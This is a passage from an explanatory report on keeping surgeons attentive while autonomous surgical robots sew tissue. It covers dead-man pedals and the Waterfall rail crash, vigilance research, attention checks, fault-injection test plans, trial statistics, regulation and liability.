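The NSW Ministry of Transport recommended correcting the pedals for drivers over 110 kg, making sure that nothing in the cab could hold a pedal down, and researching tamper-proof ways to monitor a driver's alertness continuously. The Special Commission wanted every train to have at least two independent engineering defences against an incapacitated driver. It also called for automatic train protection, which can brake a train that is going too fast. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's national rail safety regulator, ONRSR, lists the recommendation for two defences as implemented. The recommendation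 for automatic train protection was still open 15 years after the crash, with a target date of May 2021 for an alternative plan.

### From an unconscious driver to a distracted surgeon

Much of this applies to a surgical pedal. A pedal that needs only 10 N, the minimum for electrosurgical foot switches, will stay down under almost any resting foot. A designer should specify the force at which the pedal releases as well as the force that activates it. An assessor should test the release with heavy and light people, with both feet on the pedal and with crossed legs. If holding the pedal for ten minutes is uncomfortable, surgeons and nurses may also find an object to hold it down, like the flag stick.

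The guard's failure is a reason for caution about relying on a second person at the bedside. The review *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that the bedside team can disengage because the surgeon controls more of the instruments, leaving them less to do. It also reports that teams troubleshoot and communicate more promptly when they stay engaged. A bedside pedal therefore needs a holder with training and the authority to stop the robot.

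Unlike the Waterfall driver, a distracted surgeon is conscious, so an alarm can bring the surgeon's attention back. But a conscious person can also hold a pedal that an unconscious one would release, so correcting the pedal's forces doesn't prevent or detect distraction. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport, the documents on the dead-man system indicated that its designers never meant it to guard against lapses of attention.

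On railways, inattention is a more common problem than incapacity. Mok, writing for the Safety-Critical Systems Club in the UK, cites an analysis of trains that passed a stop signal. Poor driver alertness and attention caused 49% of these events, while drivers who were incapacitated or asleep accounted for another 4%. The proportions may differ in surgery, but a pedal that detected collapse but not distraction would have addressed only the smaller group of railway events.

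### How well people watch a reliable machine

The ability to keep noticing rare events, which psychologists call vigilance, declines with time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. A row of 20 stitches takes only ten minutes, but later experiments found that vigilance can decline within minutes when the signal is hard to see, as a slightly shallow stitch would be.

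People also watch a machine less carefully when it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which describes a scale for measuring this tendency, defines complacency as monitoring a system less often than the job requires, so that performance suffers. Both experts and novices become complacent, and this is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper covers, people detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but they still did worse than people doing the task manually.

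Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four in five when it alternated between high and low. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they monitored them well.

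The second experiment is reassuring for a surgeon whose only job is to watch the needle. Complacency may therefore depend heavily on what else the surgeon has to do during the ten minutes. If the hospital treats autonomous stitching as time for the surgeon to dictate notes or teach a student, the surgeon is in the same position as the people who caught a third.

Evidence from surgery is thinner and mostly concerns navigation systems, which show surgeons where their instruments are in relation to a scan. *Automation in Surgery*, a survey of 213 surgeons from 94 German hospitals, found comparatively high trust in and reliance on these systems, with signs of over-reliance in about a fifth of the surgeons. But the surgeons rated themselves, and they also thought navigation improved their awareness of the situation.

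Nelson et al. (2025) found no significant reliance on AI assistance among beginners practising a simulated keyhole navigation task. Participants trained with no assistance, passive assistance or active assistance, and all three groups improved. The pilot study was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its participants were also learning to do the task themselves rather than supervising a robot.

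Neither result shows how often a surgeon would notice a bad stitch by an autonomous robot. *The digital scalpel*, a commentary on AI in surgery, argues that surgeons will become complacent as these systems improve, but its evidence comes from aviation, nuclear power and process control. Studies of robotic assistants commonly report other outcomes. Colan and colleagues list several, including shorter completion times, lower workload, greater comfort and, in one camera study, the highest user confidence under autonomous control. Users can be confident in a robot because it works well or because they have stopped checking it, so their confidence doesn't show how closely they are watching.

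### Interruptions and the time to respond

An experiment in Leipzig comes closer to measuring a surgeon's attention during automated work. Fourteen medical students and newly qualified doctors used a motorised mill to remove bone from behind the ear of an artificial skull. Each did the operation once by hand and once with a system that stopped the mill before it reached a nerve, blood vessel or other vulnerable structure. About every 90 seconds a tone sounded, and they had to press a foot pedal as quickly as possible. Partway through, the researchers paused the operation and asked them about the anatomy and the position of the mill.

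| | Not operating | Milling by hand | Milling with automatic stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to the tone | 0.63 s | 1.04 s | 1.15 s |
| Correct answers about the anatomy, out of 3 | – | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| Operations with an injury | – | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average duration | – | 64 min | 100 min |

The automatic stop may have prevented injuries, although a difference of three could be chance. Participants who had it knew less about the anatomy in front of them but estimated the mill's distance from vulnerable structures equally well. Being busy affected their response times more than the automation did. They responded 0.52 seconds later when milling with automatic stops than when not operating, and in that time a needle moving at 5 mm/s would travel another 2.6 mm. The experiment can't show how quickly they would have reacted to an autonomous robot's mistake, because they were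 still guiding the mill by hand and a tone is much easier to notice than a misplaced needle.

Interruptions can cause errors as well as delays. Feuerbacher and colleagues tested this in 2012 by having 18 trainee surgeons remove a gallbladder in a simulator, with and without realistic distractions such as questions and a ringing phone. Eight of the 18 made a major error when distracted, compared with one when left alone. The trainees were operating by hand, so their errors appeared in the work. When a robot is sewing, distracting the surgeon with a question leads to a visible error only if the robot goes wrong while the surgeon is answering.

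No one seems to have published measurements of how long a surgeon takes to notice that an autonomous subtask is failing and take over, but researchers have measured takeover times in driving. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton prompted 26 people to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been doing something else.

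Lifting a foot is much quicker than taking a steering wheel, so these times are a poor guide to how fast a surgeon can stop the robot. They are more relevant to a handback, in which the surgeon has to understand the situation and grip the controls. A robot that has stopped with its needle in the bowel should be able to hold it there safely for half a minute or more, because some people will need that long to take over even without an emergency.

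### How the confidence gate can make attention worse

A good confidence gate seldom interrupts, so the surgeon may come to assume that any stitch it doesn't flag is safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 stitches, a surgeon who supervises one row of 20 per operation would encounter a bad stitch that the gate missed in about one operation out of ten. In the other nine, checking the unflagged stitches closely would reveal no problems.

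*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* says automation bias includes failing to act because the system issued no alert, as well as following a recommendation despite contrary information. It also warns that a probability displayed to two decimal places may seem more certain than the data justify. A steady "0.98" on the screen could therefore do harm even if the score is well calibrated. A designer can hide the score while the robot is working and use the space to direct the surgeon's limited attention to faults the software can't detect. For example, if the software cannot tell whether the needle will pass through both layers of bowel, the screen can show "Check both layers" before each entry.

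A gate that interrupts too often causes the opposite problem, because the surgeon learns to dismiss its requests quickly. In the same example, two-thirds of the 140 requests were needless. If the surgeon responds to a third of all requests by pressing "continue" without looking, 15 of the 45 bad stitches that the gate caught will go ahead anyway, three times as many as the five it missed.

The system in Leipzig produced many false stops, mainly because something had blocked the tracking camera's view. Participants couldn't immediately tell these from real warnings, so they had to look up from the microscope and check the screen to find out why the mill had stopped. They rated their frustration at 15.0 out of 20, compared with 6.4 when milling by hand. If they could have cleared every stop with one press, dismissing it would have been easier than checking the cause.

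Moving the threshold reduces one of these problems but worsens the other, so the designer should also make the request harder to dismiss. The screen could show the planned entry point and offer "Place here", "Move" and "Sew by hand" with none preselected, so that the surgeon has to decide how to handle the stitch.

### Checking that the surgeon is attending

Designers can add checks to the pedal, but each check detects only certain lapses. The table shows what would happen in three situations if the surgeon's foot stayed on the pedal.

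| Check | Surgeon collapses | Surgeon turns to talk to a nurse | Surgeon looks at the needle but thinks of something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing again at intervals | Robot stops when the press is due | Robot continues if the surgeon presses from habit | Robot continues if the surgeon presses from habit |
| Pressure within a band | Robot may stop | Robot continues | Robot continues |
| Head sensor | Robot stops if the head leaves the viewer | Robot stops if the head leaves the viewer | Robot continues |
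| Eye tracker | Robot stops | Robot stops | Robot continues |
| One press per stitch | Robot stops after the stitch | Robot continues if the surgeon presses from habit | Robot continues if the surgeon presses from habit |
| Question about the tissue | Robot waits for an answer | Surgeon has to look back | Surgeon has to think about the tissue |

Periodic pressing has the longest record because trains use it. A vigilance control waits for a set time, shows a light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. A study commissioned for the Waterfall inquiry concluded that the version on some other trains in the state would have prevented the crash. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned against treating vigilance controls as a completely reliable backup, because a train can reach a dangerous speed before the cycle ends. Only the more advanced systems, which take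 account of the train's speed and the driver's other actions, could complete the cycle in under a minute, and the robot finishes two stitches in that time.

Asking the surgeon to press every five seconds would shorten the delay, but the surgeon would soon fall into a rhythm. Random prompts would break the rhythm, but a surgeon can respond to a tone without looking at the tissue. The participants in Leipzig responded to tones with a foot while their eyes and hands were busy with another task.

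Acknowledging a warning can become so automatic that a person keeps doing it despite a serious loss of awareness. In October 1984 a passenger train passed a stop signal near Wembley Central station in London and hit a freight train, killing three passengers. British trains had a warning horn that sounded at such signals, and the brakes came on unless the driver pressed a button to acknowledge it. The driver had acknowledged the warnings during an episode of temporary amnesia. He could still respond to the horn, but he did not act on what it meant.

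A pedal that works only within a band of pressure, like the three-position switch on industrial robots, measures how hard the foot is pressing. It can detect a startled stamp, and might also detect a collapsing surgeon's leg going heavy or slack. The train at Waterfall had a similar pedal, with a centre position that the driver had to hold, and the accident is evidence that a resting leg can easily satisfy such a check. The band was wide, because a pedal that took at least 84 N to set could stay set at half that force. A narrower band would be harder to hold by accident but more tiring, which gives people a reason to wedge the pedal. A surgeon who is chatting can hold a steady pressure as easily as a driver can hold an accelerator.

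Some surgical consoles already detect the surgeon's head. The da Vinci has a sensor at its viewer and lets the instruments move only while the surgeon's head is in place. The sensor is a good check that the surgeon is present, and it limits one kind of distraction, since a surgeon can't turn to face a nurse without stopping the robot. But it doesn't detect whether the surgeon's eyes are open or which part of the picture they are looking at, and surgeons can hold a conversation without moving their heads. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* adds that surgeons immersed in the console may be less aware of the rest of the room, so a rule that keeps them there could make them slower to notice a problem with the patient outside the camera's view.

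Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) built a gaze check into a robot that drills holes in the spine for screws, described in *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*. The surgeon wears a headset that displays a model of the bone and the drill, and holds a control handle that can move by itself. Software works out what the surgeon is looking at, ignoring rapid jumps of the eye, and calculates the share of the last two seconds spent looking at the bone, drill or planned path. If the share is above 0.9, the robot drills by itself. Below 0.1 it gives no help, and in between its contribution changes gradually.

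Three people each drilled three 30 mm holes in artificial bone: one with the robot in full control, one by hand, and one with the gaze check. During each hole, they spent 20 seconds solving arithmetic problems on another screen. At its set speed of 1 mm/s, the robot could drill 20 mm in that time if it did not check their attention. Chen and colleagues report that with the gaze check, the drill moved least during the distraction and participants used less force over the whole task. Three participants are far too few to estimate how often the check would fail.

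The two-second window also responds with a delay. When a surgeon who has been watching steadily looks away, the share falls below 0.9 after 0.2 seconds and below 0.1 after 1.8 seconds. The drill slows during that period and travels about 1 mm, ignoring the extra smoothing in the software. A needle that started at 5 mm/s would travel about 5 mm under the same rule. A shorter window would respond sooner, but it would also respond to harmless glances at the patient's heart rate.

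The distraction in this experiment was easy for an eye tracker to detect because the arithmetic was on a different screen. If somebody had read the problems aloud, participants could have solved them while staring at the drill, and the software would have counted them as attentive. The gaze check also gives control to the person who has just stopped paying attention. In a demonstration run, the drill stopped because the participant wasn't pushing the handle, but a distracted surgeon might lean on it. For an autonomous subtask, it would be safer to stop the robot and require the surgeon to press the pedal again.

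Brain signals might reveal more than gaze alone. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a robot that clears blood when the surgeon seems overloaded. It estimates mental workload from an eye tracker and scalp electrodes, with 80% accuracy. At that accuracy, a check every ten seconds would be wrong about 12 times during a ten-minute row. Such errors matter little when they only start or delay suction, but they would make a very unreliable gate. Workload also differs from attention to the needle, since a surgeon worrying about another patient may have a high workload.

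Requiring one press per stitch limits how much the robot can do after the surgeon stops paying attention. During a three-minute lapse, the robot could place six stitches under one long press, but no more than one if each stitch needs its own press and the surgeon does not press again. Because this limit does not rely on evidence about human behaviour, it is more dependable than the other checks, but it fails when the surgeon presses from habit. Showing a close-up of the finished stitch and accepting the next press only after a second or two could make that less likely, although the surgeon might wait without looking.

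A question about the tissue is harder to answer without attention. Between stitches, the robot could ask the surgeon to touch the point on the screen where the last stitch went in. On an image covering 50 by 30 mm of tissue, a random touch has only about a 2% chance of landing within 3 mm of the right point, whereas a random answer to a yes-or-no question is right half the time. The question should also be about something that matters, such as whether the stitch caught both layers. The Leipzig experiment gives some support to this approach, because its questions revealed a gap in knowledge of the anatomy that a response to a tone could not have shown.

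Questions take time and can also become routine. At five seconds each, 20 questions would add 100 seconds to a row, and a surgeon may learn to glance at the screen, answer and look away. Asking after only a few randomly chosen stitches would be less of a burden. Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag to keep screeners looking. A surgical robot could similarly display a deliberately bad plan before an occasional stitch to check whether the surgeon rejects it. The software must prevent the robot from carrying out that plan, even if the surgeon approves it.

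A surgeon who answers the questions correctly may still look away during the two seconds the needle takes to cross the tissue. Only the eye tracker checks attention during that time, and its two-second window is too long to help much. The questions are therefore most useful just before the needle goes in, when an attentive surgeon can still refuse the stitch. During the crossing, protection should come mainly from limits on force and distance that work whether or not anyone is watching, as automatic train protection does.

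### A held pedal or a start button

A held pedal plausibly keeps surgeons more engaged than a button that starts the robot and lets them sit back. The small effort of keeping it pressed reminds them that the robot is moving on their authority. A surgeon who sees a problem can lift their foot instead of having to find a stop button, and the robot also stops if the surgeon walks away.

The last two advantages are mechanical and don't depend on the surgeon's engagement. There is little evidence for the claim about attention. Mok describes the dead-man switch as a passive way to monitor a driver's alertness. The drivers in New South Wales who wedged their pedals evidently found them a burden, and some had complained of injuries similar to repetitive strain. Most of Fontanelli and colleagues' participants felt less in control with a held pedal, but that study compared the pedal with steering,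 not with a start button.

A start button with no further checks could easily be worse than a held pedal. Another option is a button that permits one stitch at a time, with a stop control under the surgeon's hand and a question about the tissue before the next stitch. The surgeon would then have to look at the bowel 20 times, whereas one long pedal press might not require looking at all. A designer could also use a held pedal that permits one stitch per press, with a tissue check before some of the presses. Until somebody compares how many bad stitches surgeons notice with each control, the risk analysis should credit the pedal with a faster stop and a check that the surgeon is present, but not with keeping the surgeon's attention.

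## Testing the gates and judging whether they are safe enough

An assessor can test most of the machinery with nobody at the controls, but the surgeon is harder to test because the trials have to show how often someone who isn't expecting trouble notices a bad stitch and releases the pedal in time. A test plan can start with the hazards of the subtask and the robot's response to each, then add trials with a surgeon, a distraction and a delay.

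### Listing the hazards

The assessor takes the subtask one motion at a time. For each hazard, the list should give what could detect it and a limit beyond which the trial counts as a failure. A list for one bowel stitch might begin like this:

| Motion | Hazard | What could detect it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing the needle to the tissue | The bowel has moved since the surgeon approved the plan | Tissue tracking, surgeon | Needle enters within 1 mm of the right point |
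| Driving it through | A blood vessel lies just over 2 mm beyond the path | Surgeon | Needle stops within 2 mm |
| Driving it through | The needle catches one layer instead of two | Sensor in the jaw, surgeon | Nobody tightens the stitch |
| Pulling it out | The gripper drops the needle | Confidence score, surgeon | Arm stops within 5 mm |
| Tightening | The thread cuts into the bowel | Force limit | Force stays below the set value |

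These limits are examples. The assessor should set the real ones before the first trial, because a team with a deadline may well decide that a 3 mm needle overrun was harmless after seeing it happen.

The entry "Surgeon" in the third column is a guess until somebody tests it. Robots that work on bone depend on registration, the alignment of the robot's map with the patient's body, and surgeons are supposed to notice when it is wrong. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describe their own earlier tests of this for spine surgery. People could tell large errors from small ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify the alignment reliably. An automatic checker covered in the same review failed in over 6% of cases. If surgeons can't see a fault when they are attentive and undistracted, testing them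 with distractions is pointless, and the designer needs another sensor.

### Injecting the faults

The assessor then creates faults on purpose, using a phantom or excised tissue.

| Fault | How to create it | The trial fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck pedal | Clamp the pedal down as the foot lifts; separately, short-circuit one contact | The robot starts another stitch, the separate stop button doesn't work, or the robot keeps moving when the contacts disagree |
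| Lost signal | Unplug the network cable, then reconnect it with the pedal still down | The needle travels farther than the watchdog's timeout should allow, or the robot restarts without a fresh press |
| Frozen picture | Repeat one video frame while pedal messages continue | The robot keeps moving once the picture is older than the limit |
| Tissue shift | Slide the phantom 4 mm after the surgeon approves the plan | The needle goes in at the old place |
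| Confident error | Hide the real ink dot and add a false one | The needle passes its limit before the surgeon stops it |

The first four faults mainly test the machine, so engineers can automate them and run thousands of trials overnight. They should inject each fault during every motion of the stitch, since pulling a cable while the needle is clear of the bowel is a very easy case. They should also test a tissue shift just below the robot's limit. STAR's rule tolerated movements of up to 3 mm, so a 2.9 mm shift would show how well the robot stitches when the rule doesn't trigger.

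The confident error mainly tests the surgeon. The assessor should first check that the confidence score stays above the threshold with the false dot in place. If the score drops below it, the robot will stop by itself and the trial won't test the surgeon.

An outside camera should measure how far the needle travels, with a small light in its view that turns on when the fault begins. The robot's own log is unreliable for this measurement because a fault that delays the software may also delay the log's timestamps.

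### Adding distraction and delay

In the next trials, a surgeon operates the controls first undisturbed, then with a secondary task, then with added delay, and finally with both. Once this test procedure works, different surgeons should go through the four conditions in different orders, so that practice doesn't hide how much the secondary task and delay worsen performance.

The secondary task should resemble something that happens in an operating room. In one version, an anaesthetist could ask questions aloud, which would divert the surgeon's attention but let them keep their eyes on the needle. In another, the surgeon could check a scan on a second screen. The delay should affect both the picture and the pedal signal, and it should vary as it does on a real connection.

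Distraction and delay also need to be tested together. With the illustrative times used earlier, a needle moving at 5 mm/s travels about 5.8 mm before it stops. A network delay of 0.4 seconds adds 2 mm. If distraction slows the surgeon by 0.52 seconds, the extra time that participants in Leipzig needed while milling, it adds another 2.6 mm. Either one alone leaves the needle inside its 10 mm path through the tissue, but together they bring the distance to about 10.4 mm, so the needle passes all the way through before it stops. The combined effect could also be larger than the sum, because a surgeon who looks back at the screen has to interpret an image that is already out of date.

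In every trial, the assessor should record four things:

- Time to release: from the fault's appearance on the surgeon's screen until the pedal's contacts change.
- Distance travelled: from the start of the fault until the tool stands still.
- Harm: what the needle did to the phantom, such as tearing it or touching a tube that represents a blood vessel.
- Requests answered without looking: cases in which the surgeon pressed "continue" without their gaze reaching the tissue after the request appeared.

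A trial fails when the tool passes the limit in the hazard list, however quickly the surgeon reacted. If the surgeon answers a request without looking, that should be treated as a failure even if the stitch turns out well, because the surgeon's judgment had no part in it. The assessor should also count needless stops, because otherwise a robot that hardly ever moves would pass.

Average release times can be misleading because they leave out the worst trials, those in which the surgeon never lifted the pedal and so has no release time. It is better to report the proportion of faults that surgeons stopped within the limit, followed by the slowest release times.

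### How many trials are enough

Suppose a surgeon fails to stop a given fault with probability p. The chance of n independent trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
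|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Three hundred trials with no failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 raises that upper bound to about 1.6%.

The 300 trials also have to test the same combination of fault and condition. Five faults under four conditions make 20 combinations, so 300 trials spread evenly across them give 15 each. Fifteen trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 18% for that combination, such as a confident error with distraction and delay. Testing every combination 300 times would take 6,000 trials. Since engineers can automate most tests of the machine, the surgeons' time should go mainly to confident errors in the two distracted conditions.

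Independence is the other difficulty. If ten surgeons do 30 trials each, one surgeon's results will resemble each other, because some people watch more closely than others. Statisticians allow for this with a correlation ρ between trials by the same person:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per surgeon. With ρ at 0.1, the 300 trials count as about 77 independent trials, and the bound rises to nearly 4%. In the extreme case, where each surgeon either always or never notices the fault, they count as ten and the bound is 26%. When no trial fails, the assessor can't estimate ρ from the pass/fail results and has to assume a value or estimate one from the release times. Recruiting more surgeons for fewer trials each is safer.

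To judge whether a bound is good enough, the assessor has to convert it into a failure rate per operation. In the earlier example, the confidence gate missed five bad stitches in 1,000, or one in every ten joins of 20 stitches. If surgeons let at most 1% of those through, a bad stitch gets past both gates in at most about one join in 1,000. If the evidence shows only that they let at most 9.5% through, the limit is about one join in 100. ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't supply the numbers. A reasonable benchmark is how often the same surgeons leave a bad stitch when they steer the robot themselves on the same phantom.

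### Surgeons who know a fault is coming

Surgeons who know that the assessor is going to create faults will look better than they are, even over 300 independent trials. In a 2000 review of braking times, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect to, 1.25 seconds for an ordinary but unexpected signal and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. A needle moving at 5 mm/s would travel 4 mm in the 0.8 seconds that surprise adds.

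People are also more likely to miss things they don't expect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A surgeon who meets a fault in every third stitch is much closer to the first condition, while a surgeon using a good robot in a hospital would rarely see a fault and is closer to the second.

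The first fault each surgeon meets is the best evidence, because after it the surgeon knows what the study is about. But 30 surgeons provide only 30 first faults, which support a bound of 9.5% at best. The assessor would need 300 surgeons to reach a bound of 1% this way.

A compromise is to make faults rare. At one fault in 50 stitches, 300 faults require 15,000 stitches, or 125 hours of sewing at 30 seconds per stitch. Thirty surgeons could do this in just over four hours each, spread over several sessions. They would have to consent beforehand to faults at unannounced times. Each would meet about ten faults, so the trials would still not be fully independent. The assessor can compare each surgeon's response to the first fault with their responses to later ones to see how much expecting faults helped.

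Four hours is still not six months of routine use, so some of the evidence on complacency has to come from hospitals.

### Keeping records in clinical use

For each operation, the robot should record:

- when the pedal went down and came up, as each contact registered it
- every confidence score, the threshold in force and the age of the image behind the score
- the plan the surgeon approved and any later change to it
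- each request, the surgeon's answer and the time they took to give it
- the commanded and measured positions of the tool
- every stop, override and handback, with its cause
- the software version

Saving several seconds of video from before each stop would help an investigator see what the surgeon could see. The log also has to link to the patient's later record, because a leak may not appear for days.

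A log of stops omits bad stitches that neither gate caught, so somebody should review the video of a random sample of stitches that went ahead without a request. The same review can help explain changes in surgeons' behaviour. If the typical time to answer a request falls from six seconds in the first month to one second in the sixth, surgeons may have become better at judging stitches or may have stopped looking at them, and only the video can show which.

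Hospitals also have to decide who may see the recordings. The agenda for the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026) session in July included the governance of "black box" recording as a learning system. Surgeons have good reason to resist recording if managers discipline someone for every late release. But a log that nobody outside the department can examine is of little use to an injured patient.

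Records from before a software update may not show how the new version will behave. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the options the FDA is considering for changes to generative AI in devices, from documentation in the manufacturer's own quality system to FDA authorization before the change. Whatever the legal route, the fault tests should be repeated after any update that affects the score or the robot's movements.

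### What standards and regulators require

The main standards and laws require controls that can stop the machine, and some also require an interface that makes proper supervision possible. None of them requires proof that the surgeon is paying attention.

IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019, covers the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance means clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer could reasonably count stopping when the pedal is released as one of these functions, and would then have to show that the robot still stops when a part fails. The standard contains no test of whether the person holding the pedal is watching.

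The underlying general standard, IEC 60601-1, comes a little closer in its rules for moving parts that could trap somebody. It accepts a control the operator must keep pressed as protection if the operator can see the movement and can be relied on to respond in time to prevent harm. An assessor could apply the same reasoning to a needle, even though the rule concerns trapping. But a surgeon can have a needle in view while thinking about another patient, and the rule doesn't specify how to show that the response is reliable. The trials with distraction and delay would be one way to do so.

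IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) is a technical report on medical equipment with a degree of autonomy. It offers guidance and sets no requirements, but its separation of monitoring from execution is useful in a hazard list. When the robot takes over suturing, the surgeon's job becomes monitoring, so the assessor should treat a lapse in monitoring as a separate hazard.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most explicit about human oversight. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The provider must enable them, where appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training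 and authority.

These duties require manufacturers and hospitals to make it possible for surgeons to pay attention. A manufacturer could warn about over-reliance in training and on the screen, and a hospital could appoint a qualified surgeon, without showing that the surgeon watched a particular stitch. But a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that people can "effectively" oversee the robot if it knew from its own trials that distracted surgeons miss most of the errors the robot makes with high confidence.

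Article 14 would apply to a surgical robot if its AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body to assess it. A confidence gate that learned from data would probably qualify, while a plain pedal would not. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in such products, but an amendment that EU legislators agreed in May 2026 moves it to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply directly, so manufacturers should check the status of that proposal before relying on these dates.

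The US FDA has no guidance specifically for autonomous surgical robots. It posted a draft on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September, according to its *CDRH New* page (2026). Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reports that the 50 pages cover subjects including stability, delay, control of instrument motion, software, clinical data and training. But Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) explains that the draft excludes autonomous robots and remote operation from another room, although the agency says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them.

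The FDA took up the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December. According to FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the purpose was to learn from users, manufacturers and others to help the agency evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the subjects. A workshop creates no requirements, but guidance may follow. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

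FDA staff are aware of the problem of attention. That August, Agler's presentation *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026) listed risks that autonomy can add, including errors that the machine carries out before the user can interrupt, clinicians who defer to a system that is wrong, and operators who lose track of the patient's condition. Agler's possible remedies are all forms of testing, such as human factors, bench, animal and clinical studies, and none would monitor attention during an operation. Agler also warned that adding autonomy can move a device from the moderate-risk class to one that needs full premarket approval. SAGES (2025), a surgeons' society, raises a related problem, arguing that the present classes suit devices with fixed functions.

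An FDA review could consider surgeons' attention through human factors testing. The special controls for MIRA, a small teleoperated robot, require testing to demonstrate that its interfaces "support safe use in all use environments", according to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*. The FDA's general guidance from 2016 recommends testing at least 15 people from each group of users. That is enough to find many design flaws, but if all 15 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 18%. A manufacturer could include a task in which surgeons have to notice a misplaced stitch while answering a question. The results would be evidence about surgeons in general before the robot goes on sale, but would not show whether a particular surgeon was attentive during an operation.

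Another idea is to ask for more evidence as autonomy increases. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid from August that rates a function by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. A robot that sews bowel would rank high on both. The discussion paper covers only generative AI and proposes no policy, but the principle would suit any surgical robot.

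### Responsibility when the pedal stayed down

Suppose a needle enters a blood vessel because the software mistakes a blood spot for the entry point. The confidence score is 0.98, and the surgeon's foot is on the pedal throughout.

One view is that the surgeon is responsible, because the surgeon approved the plan, permitted the whole movement by holding down the pedal and could have stopped it by lifting a foot. Nobody else in the room had the same combination of authority, training and view of the operation. A clear rule also gives the patient somebody to hold to account and the surgeon a reason to watch. Cho and colleagues report that legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome stays with humans, however much the technology assists them.

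A surgeon may have a stop control but no real chance to use it in time. In a 2016 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. A held pedal could easily put a surgeon in this position, because it records consent to whatever the robot does. If the error became visible when the needle was 4 mm from the vessel, the needle would have reached the vessel 0.8 seconds later. With the illustrative delay of 1.1 seconds before braking starts, even a surgeon who was watching closely would have been too late.

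Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, separate the surgeon's duty to supervise from responsibility after a harmful autonomous action. They see no substantive problem when the surgeon steers, because the surgeon then keeps real control of each step. For autonomous robots, they want the form of human control to vary with the level of autonomy and with whether the tissue is rigid or soft. They also accept that letting the robot act without such control may benefit the patient in some emergencies. Under this approach, it is unfair to blame a surgeon for failing to supervise when nobody could have done so.

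The manufacturer may be liable whatever the surgeon did. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in the robot and the surgeon's act together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the patient the same amount, even if the surgeon was holding the pedal. The manufacturer might then seek a contribution from the surgeon or hospital under national law. The patient still has to show that the robot was defective, but a court presumes this if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered. Detailed logs are therefore in the patient's interest, and sometimes in the manufacturer's.

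The hospital may share responsibility if it expected the surgeon to teach or dictate notes during the stitching, or never provided training on faults that the score misses. Remote surgery also involves a network operator and perhaps a second surgeon. A Society of Robotic Surgery panel (2026) was still asking which aspects of telesurgery concern the device and which concern infrastructure, licensing or liability.

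An investigator can narrow the dispute by establishing whether the fault was visible on the surgeon's screen, whether there was enough time to stop the needle, and what the surgeon was doing during that time. Knowing that the pedal was pressed doesn't establish any of this. If the surgeon had five seconds and spent them reading messages, they deserve much of the blame. But if three in ten attentive surgeons missed the same fault in the manufacturer's own trials, it is hard to call a surgeon who missed it in an operation careless.
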